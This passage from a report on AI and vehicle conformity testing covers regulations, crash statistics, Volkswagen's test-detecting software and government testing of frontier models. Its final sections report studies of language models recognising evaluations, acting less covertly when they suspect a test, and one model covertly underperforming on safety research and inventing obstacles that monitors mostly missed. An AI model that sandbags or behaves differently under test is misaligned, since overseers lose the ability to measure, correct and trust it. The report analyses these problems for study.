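Plans can also become outdated, because test data that represented a hospital's patients in 2026 may not represent them in 2030. FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep their data sets relevant and whether they will monitor performance in use. A manufacturer may answer that it won't if it can explain why monitoring is unnecessary.

These risks are fairly small for a device like the feeding-tube reader, because a plan can cover only specific changes within the device's intended use and a radiologist still reads every X-ray. They are larger for a device that updates itself differently at each hospital, because there is no single version to test. Congress has already given FDA the power to set performance requirements for changes made under a plan and to require notification when a device doesn't work as intended. FDA could also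 ask manufacturers to submit test results for each update when they release it. They would not have to wait for approval, and reviewers could compare the results with the plan while the version was still in use.

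## Automated vehicles: approval before sale and checks on the road

Car regulators face the same problem with software updates as the FDA, and they address it under two opposite systems. In the European Union and Japan, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator investigates if something goes wrong. Both systems developed around parts such as brakes and headlamps, which engineers can test quickly. Testing a self-driving car also requires judging how it drives.

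### Type approval and self-certification

Type approval across borders is based on a UN treaty, the 1958 Agreement. An approval authority, usually helped by a private testing company, checks a vehicle type against UN regulations. Other countries that apply the same regulation must then accept the approval without testing the vehicle again. The United States, Canada and China have not joined. They belong to a 1998 agreement under which countries write common technical rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members of this agreement do not have to recognise each other's approvals.

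Mutual recognition saves manufacturers a lot of money, but it makes the system only as strict as its most lenient authority. Manufacturers can choose where to apply, and they pay fees to the authorities and testing companies that assess them.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and need no approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which lets a manufacturer check its own compliance. NHTSA can test cars bought from dealers, investigate suspected defects and order recalls.

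The two systems differ most when no rule exists. Under type approval, a manufacturer generally can't sell a car with a feature that the regulations don't yet allow, whereas under self-certification it can. No US federal standard covers how an automated system drives, so an American robotaxi company certifies the car's brakes and airbags but not its behaviour at a junction.

Faults in how automated vehicles drive show up on the road. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported the incidents using footage from its buses' cameras. An approval test could have included a stopped school bus only if its designers had thought of that situation.

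### A pass mark for lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first international regulation to let a car drive itself while the driver looks away. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The driver must take over when the system signals, and the car must stop on its own if the driver doesn't respond. The original limit of 60 km/h confined the system to slow traffic. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

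The regulation's guidance describes three dangerous situations: another car cuts into the lane, the car in front swerves to reveal an obstacle, or the car in front brakes hard. In each, the system should avoid any crash that a simulated competent driver would avoid. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking.

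For a car that cuts in, the regulation also contains a formula. Once the other car is about 30 cm inside the lane, the system must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than

*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The fraction comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the system's reaction. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 30 km/h. The difference is 8.3 m/s, so the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the other car cuts in nine metres ahead and the system hits it, the system fails. At eight metres, a crash would not count against it. At a speed difference of 50 km/h, the limit rises to about 21 metres.

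The testing company examines the manufacturer's safety documents, runs these situations on a track, and takes the car onto public roads. It chooses the speeds, the gaps and the road route, so the manufacturer can't tune the system to a few known values. This test is much better designed than one in which the provider writes its own questions, as in China.

The benchmark is still narrow. The simulated driver only reacts, whereas a careful human who sees a car closing on a slow lorry in the next lane will often ease off before the car pulls out. The benchmark also covers only three motorway situations, which are a small part of driving, and nobody has written a similar formula for situations such as a cyclist wobbling past parked cars.

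### Tying the approval to a software version

An approval is of little use if the manufacturer can replace the software soon afterwards. UN Regulation 156, which took effect alongside Regulation 157, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. The authority certifies this system for up to three years.

Cars can also carry an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The number for lane keeping, for example, is called R157SWIN, and an inspector can read it through a standard socket in the car. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the approval covers. A new music app doesn't, so the number stays the same. If an update changes when the car brakes for other road users, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and then changes the number.

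An inspector can therefore check whether the car's declared version matches the approved one, which nobody can do with a New York hiring tool. But a matching number doesn't show how the software behaves. The manufacturer also decides first whether an update matters, and the effect of updating a learned driving model, like that of retraining the loan model, is hard to judge without rerunning the tests. The regulation has no general equivalent of the FDA's advance approval of changes.

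Some governments want fewer repeat approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN working papers, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities assess how a manufacturer manages its AI, covering data, training, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that manufacturers would not need new approval for model updates. Authorities would then check the organisation instead of the system, and this check would have the same weaknesses as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

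### The global rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully self-driving cars in two near-identical texts, one for each of two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement and leads to approvals that other countries must recognise. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

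Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) suggested when it reported in July that the rules would take effect in about a month. The 1998 text needed no objection period, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers until countries adopt it.

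The rules combine four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the manufacturer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | Shows that it controls risk from design to retirement, with internal and independent audits | A fault in a well-run firm's product |
| Safety case | Argues from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | A hazard nobody thought of |
| Tests | Uses simulation, tracks and public roads | Rare events, and errors in the simulation |
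| Monitoring in service | Watches the fleet, investigates incidents and reports them | Problems the firm doesn't look for |

A safety case is a structured argument in which each claim about safety rests on stated evidence. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi will not hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The company argues that the car passes parked vans at no more than 30 km/h, that its sensors detect the child at least ten metres away, and that it can stop in about 7.5 metres, given a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². The evidence might include track runs with a dummy, thousands of simulated cases and speed records from the company's fleet.

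An assessor would look for the weakest step in the argument. For example, on a wet road where the car can brake at only 3.5 m/s², it needs about 12.4 metres to stop and hits the child. The company would have to add a lower speed limit for wet roads and show that the car obeys it. The main advantage of laying out the argument this way is that it is easier to challenge than a folder of test results. But the structure doesn't help an assessor who accepts the ten-metre figure without checking it.

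The rules contain no equivalent of the cut-in formula. They state, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. At a March session, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is probably unavoidable, because engineers could list the main dangers of motorway lane keeping, but a rule for every kind of road and vehicle would need thousands of formulas.

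The overall standard is the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver. GlobalAutoRegs summarises draft guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it applies this standard, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company might compare its crash rate with accident statistics, while another compares its car's braking with a simulated driver's. A buyer couldn't compare the results, as with loan models tested on different metrics. Consumer Reports (2026), an American organisation that tests products, told NHTSA that the standard isn't enough without objective criteria. It also warned that a safety case could become a mere documentation exercise if nobody independent checks it.

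A September 2026 paper from Britain identifies requirements in the text that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The guidance on interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027, some weeks after Regulation 185 takes effect. Japan has asked how to handle end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the car's movements. In the example of the parked van, engineers could point to the line of code that limits the car's speed. An end-to-end system may have no such line, in which case the company could only show that the car had slowed down in every case it tried.

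The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles and has not had to wait for the UN. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines a safety management system, set traffic scenarios and reporting from cars in use. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, can approve such vehicles in small series once it has certified the manufacturer's safety management, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

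### The American position in 2026

The United States voted for the global rules, but the vote doesn't bind it to adopt them. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it can't incorporate the rules only has to explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its own regulations.

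American rule-making has concentrated on removing obstacles to automated vehicles. Many federal standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals can't meet them. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the gear display requirement for automated vehicles without manual controls, and proposed similar changes to the rules on windscreen wipers and defrosting. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announces a further proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement. These changes make sense, since nobody in such a car needs to see through the windscreen to drive, but they don't add any test of the software to replace the human driver's licence.

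Until the standards change, a company can ask for an exemption. On 29 July 2026 Amazon's Zoox became the first to win one for paid rides in a robotaxi built without human controls, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Popa's *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026). Companies that add sensors to ordinary cars, as Waymo has done, can keep the steering wheel and need no exemption. Cars without a steering wheel therefore get the closest federal scrutiny before launch, although having one has little to do with how well a car drives itself.

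After launch, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2026 it asked for approval to continue the reporting for three more years in a streamlined form. Consumer Reports supports the reporting but wants companies to also state how many miles their systems drove. Without mileage, a company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles looks five times worse than one with ten crashes in one million miles, even though its crash rate is 20 times lower.

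Broader federal rules are still some way off. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 for new guidance on subjects such as safety cases and safety management, but the guidance will be voluntary. The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

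People often suggest that a company should test its cars by driving them until the results are clear. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles that would take, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%, so *rn* must be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. The safety tester with 3,000 loan applications relied on the same rule. Here it gives

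*n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover 275 million miles. A safe fleet could still fail the test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. After one death, the company would need 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence, and after two, 578 million.

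Driving these distances would only show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. To measure its death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96), which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, more than any regulator could demand before sale. The calculations also assume that the cars stay the same. A company that updates its software every month never drives 275 million miles on one version, so strictly speaking it has to argue that miles driven on earlier versions still count.

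When RAND published the figures, no fleet had come close to them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has since reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. At its summer 2025 pace of about 2.4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million by autumn 2026. Baidu, the largest operator in China, had reported about 87 million driverless miles by late 2025.

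Waymo's cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, so reaching 275 million miles isn't enough to settle the comparison with human drivers. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. Human drivers appear to have caused both crashes. Leaving such crashes out would be reasonable, but the human fatality rate would then also have to exclude deaths in crashes that human drivers were involved in but didn't cause. That would lower the human rate and increase the number of miles needed.

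Injuries are far more common than deaths, so crash studies provide much more evidence about them. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team from Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but this estimate has a wide margin of error because there were so few such crashes. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

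Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the human figures need adjusting because people often don't report minor crashes. But the differences are too large for such adjustments to explain, and they appear in two different sources of data. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. It does not establish their death rate, and it does not apply to another company's cars or to snowy country roads.

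Regulators could also learn from near misses, which are even more frequent. In October 2026 the European Commission presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. Its best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving 88% of the time. With such data, regulators might notice that a fleet has started to leave smaller gaps long before anyone dies. They would first have to validate the measure on automated cars, because software that reacts in a fraction of a second may be safe at distances that would be dangerous for a person.

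### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Statistics can't help when a vehicle behaves differently in the test than on the road. The best-documented example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The United States and Europe both approve car emissions before sale, so these cars had passed official tests in both places.

In those tests, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. This made results easy to compare but also let software detect the test. In its notice of violation of September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how the cars' software checked the speed, how long the engine had been running, the atmospheric pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it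 weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Researchers found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary traffic, using portable equipment. Their May 2014 report found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in roller tests at California's state laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software fix, but regulators kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide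 contained the software used to cheat.

The limit was sensible and the laboratories measured accurately. The official process failed only because the cars could detect the test from its conditions. Regulation 156 would not have caught this, because the cars would have shown the correct number for their approved software. Some language models can also recognise tests, even though no engineer wrote a rule for it.

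### Testing the cars that people actually drive

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. Lawmakers first allowed diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise, and later reduced this to 1.43 times. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so software can't recognise the test by matching the trip to a published pattern. It could still be designed to detect the test from other signs, such as the weight of the equipment.

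The other remedy is an in-service conformity check, in which testers borrow cars from ordinary owners and measure whether they still meet the limits. The cars can be up to five years old or have driven up to 100,000 km. The manufacturer can't prepare them for the test, and testers can also find parts that have worn out too soon. Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, for safety as well as emissions. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

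For a country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year, that means only 70 checks. If a manufacturer has put cheating software in every car of a type, testing one on the road can be enough, as the West Virginia engineers showed. Seventy checks are much less useful for finding scattered faults. They would all miss a defect present in 1% of cars about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), and they are useless for measuring a death rate as low as one per 100 million miles.

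Automated driving needs both large amounts of fleet data and some evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer. Regulation 185 provides mainly fleet data, since the company monitors its own cars and reports what it finds. The authority can demand further tests, but a system could in principle drive unusually well on a test track, either because it detects the track from the empty lanes and foam pedestrians or because its developers trained it on similar scenes. For robotaxis, an authority could easily avoid this problem by having inspectors book rides as ordinary passengers and record how the car responds to cyclists, roadworks and stopped school buses.

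## The most capable AI models: government testing without a public pass mark

Governments also test the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They look for abilities that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Very little of this is conformance testing. The United States has a threshold for hacking ability but keeps it classified, Britain's government testers report what they find without setting a pass mark, and the EU lets each developer set its own limits.

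### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

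A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. A bank or power company among the partners could use it to find and fix security flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the 30 days as coming before wider release, and mentions an earlier draft with 90 days. In the order's text, the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

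The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Being covered therefore doesn't count as failing, and a developer may sell a covered model however capable it is at hacking. In China a provider wants a high score, whereas a high score on the NSA's benchmark brings government scrutiny, so a developer in a hurry would prefer a low one or could choose not to take part.

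Developers may find it hard to stay out. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the review periods and partner lists could become something companies feel they must accept. The government also has other ways to put pressure on a developer. It had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. Within two weeks of the order, federal officials barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI.

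### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). A White House official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

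Some of the framework's contents leaked the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed at White House meetings said that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It limits which employees can use a model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

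The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. That is an odd gap for a safety test, because developers can't recall downloaded copies if someone finds a dangerous ability after release, whereas they can withdraw a closed model. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy. The best open models also come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

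The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The claim about companies goes beyond the order, which gives nobody the power to stop a release. The claim about customers is stronger, since the government does help select the trusted partners.

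The lawsuit has produced little. In mid-September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly". On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the subject. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

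Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the withheld records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials seem to have been clearing partners for at least one model five weeks before they finished the framework. The government is also withholding a draft executive order, which it cites as its record on the legal authority for the process.

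### Secrecy and the NSA's two jobs

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train on them, as Chinese providers can on their own question banks. A detailed list of which tasks today's models can complete would also help attackers choose a model. The government argues too that the list of trusted partners comes from confidential customer lists, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

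These reasons apply to the tasks, the results and the customers, but much less to the rules of the process, such as who reviews a model, what counts as state of the art, and how a developer can dispute a decision. The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking. As for the framework, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes only that the order doesn't require officials to publish it. They could have released a version without the sensitive parts. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

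The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another objection to the process, that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is too high, outsiders can't tell, because the models that escape designation look like any others until someone uses one in a serious attack. The NSA may also have its own interest in early access, because its work includes breaking into foreign networks. Its deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

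The federation proposes adding outside assessors between the developers and the agencies. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, cleared staff and testing experience. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

This would separate testing from decision-making, as ordinary conformity assessment often does, without making the benchmark public. The research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which removes one conflict of interest. But they would be chosen by the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they could resist pressure from OpenAI more easily than pressure from the NSA, whose threshold they are supposed to check. A centre that also reported directly to Congress would be more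 convincing.

### Government testers in Washington and London

The US government also tests models through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

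NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with those three companies in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do instead of how often it refuses. CAISI can run the tests in classified facilities and with experts from other agencies. Developers receive findings but no certificate. The aims are to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed.

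In a joint test from December 2024, the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American institute gave it 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). If the 40 are a fair sample of similar challenges, the margin of error on o1's score is about 15 percentage points. Even a precise score would be of little use to a regulator, because nobody had specified how much hacking ability would be too much.

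Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research body inside a government department. It tests models with the developers' consent and has no power to stop a release. When the government launched the institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator and would not aim to designate any system as safe. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried, but that the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general method of getting biological weapons advice rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is a useful safety finding, but to turn it into a conformance test, someone would have to decide whether seven hours is enough.

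The British and American institutes have fared very differently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the British one as its government's main office for overseeing frontier AI, and says American testing has little influence over outcomes. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns's successor had also left and that the centre had no permanent director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

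The order to stop publishing drew complaints from both parties. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, because it helps American companies that build models and benchmarks. The ban seems not to have covered everything, since the centre's page at NIST lists work on two open models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. If this pattern continues, an American hospital considering a Chinese model will be able to read its government's tests of that model, but not of the American alternatives.

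### Why a score says little about use

A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to do more. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network, but succeeds in only 1% of attempts. A tester who runs 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while a criminal who runs 1,000 will almost certainly get in. Because software attempts are easy to repeat, a success rate that looks like failure in a laboratory can be high enough for an attacker.

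The result also depends on what the tester gives the model to work with. Suppose the secret threshold were 50 tasks out of 100. A model might complete 41 when it can only write text, and 58 when it can run programs, look things up and keep trying for a day. The same weights would then count as a covered model in the second set-up but not in the first. Users also keep inventing better tools after a model's release, so its abilities can grow even though the model itself doesn't change. Drift in medical devices mostly threatened to make a system worse than its test result, whereas here the system may become more capable, and more dangerous, than it was when tested.

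Testing a model without its safeguards exaggerates what most users of a commercial chatbot can do with it, because their version refuses to write malware. But it is the right way to test what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a skilled attacker could do after getting around the refusals. A regulator that wanted a pass mark would have to specify which version it applied to, as China's standard does by applying its 90% mark before output filters.

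Timing causes a similar problem. According to the *Scoop* article, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to final as possible. Testing a model late makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves the developer less time to fix anything. It also doesn't prove that the released model is the one the government examined.

Testers can get closer to the real question by measuring uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without it. NIST has published draft practices for uplift studies and is taking comments until February 2027. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do a task with the model or with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Suppose 8 of 40 people with the model succeed at a laboratory task that stands in for making a weapon, and 4 of 40 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage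 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the model might not help at all or might raise the success rate by 25 points. These studies are slow and expensive, and the developer may well have released a newer model by the time researchers have recruited enough people for a clear answer.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model can learn to recognise tests from its ordinary training, so it may behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

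Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured this by asking models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows that models can spot a test when asked to, but not that they think about it unprompted or act differently as a result.

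Other work from 2025 provided some evidence of that. OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from their users. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in tests of OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common. So part of the improvement may not carry over to real use, and the team couldn't say how much.

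By 2026 the problem had begun to stop assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, describes how Apollo examined an early version. Remarks that it was being tested appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo expected to learn little about its real tendencies without substantial further work, and gave no formal assessment. I think that was the right response, but a laboratory with a fixed procedure and a form to complete would find it hard to give.

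Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of a certain kind of task, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. A tester who runs 500 tasks would expect to see two cases of misbehaviour instead of ten, and would estimate the rate at 0.4%. Running more tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

Models can also perform below their ability for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as research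 to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Unlike an open refusal, which is visible in the results, covert underperformance looks like a lack of ability, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

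Testers who saw only the safety version of the tasks would have put the model's ability at less than two-thirds of what it showed in the other version. OpenAI found the gap by comparing matched tasks. Government testers could likewise give a model each hacking task with several different stated purposes and treat its highest score as the best estimate of its ability. The study doesn't show that hacking tests produce a similar gap, but a model might well have doubts about a request to break into a computer network.

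### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Unlike the NSA's threshold, the main criterion for this category is public. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than three times the threshold.

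Anyone with the two figures can do this calculation before training begins. But it measures how much computation goes into training a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A smaller model trained on better data might be more dangerous, and the Commission can add such a model to the list.

Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no maximum score for any dangerous ability. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which independent experts drew up for the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

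Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer defines levels of risk for its models, decides which levels are acceptable, and tests each model against them. Four subjects are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over AI. The developer sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. Two developers could choose different limits and both comply, as with the loan model under the Act's high-risk rules.

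The Code addresses several weaknesses in capability tests. Developers must try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, with suitable tools and enough computing time, and must guard against models deceiving their testers. They must also generally bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. The last exception may matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work.

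Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can be as high as those for high-risk systems. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so the Commission, like the American car regulator, would usually act after the model was in use.

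### Who would test under an American law

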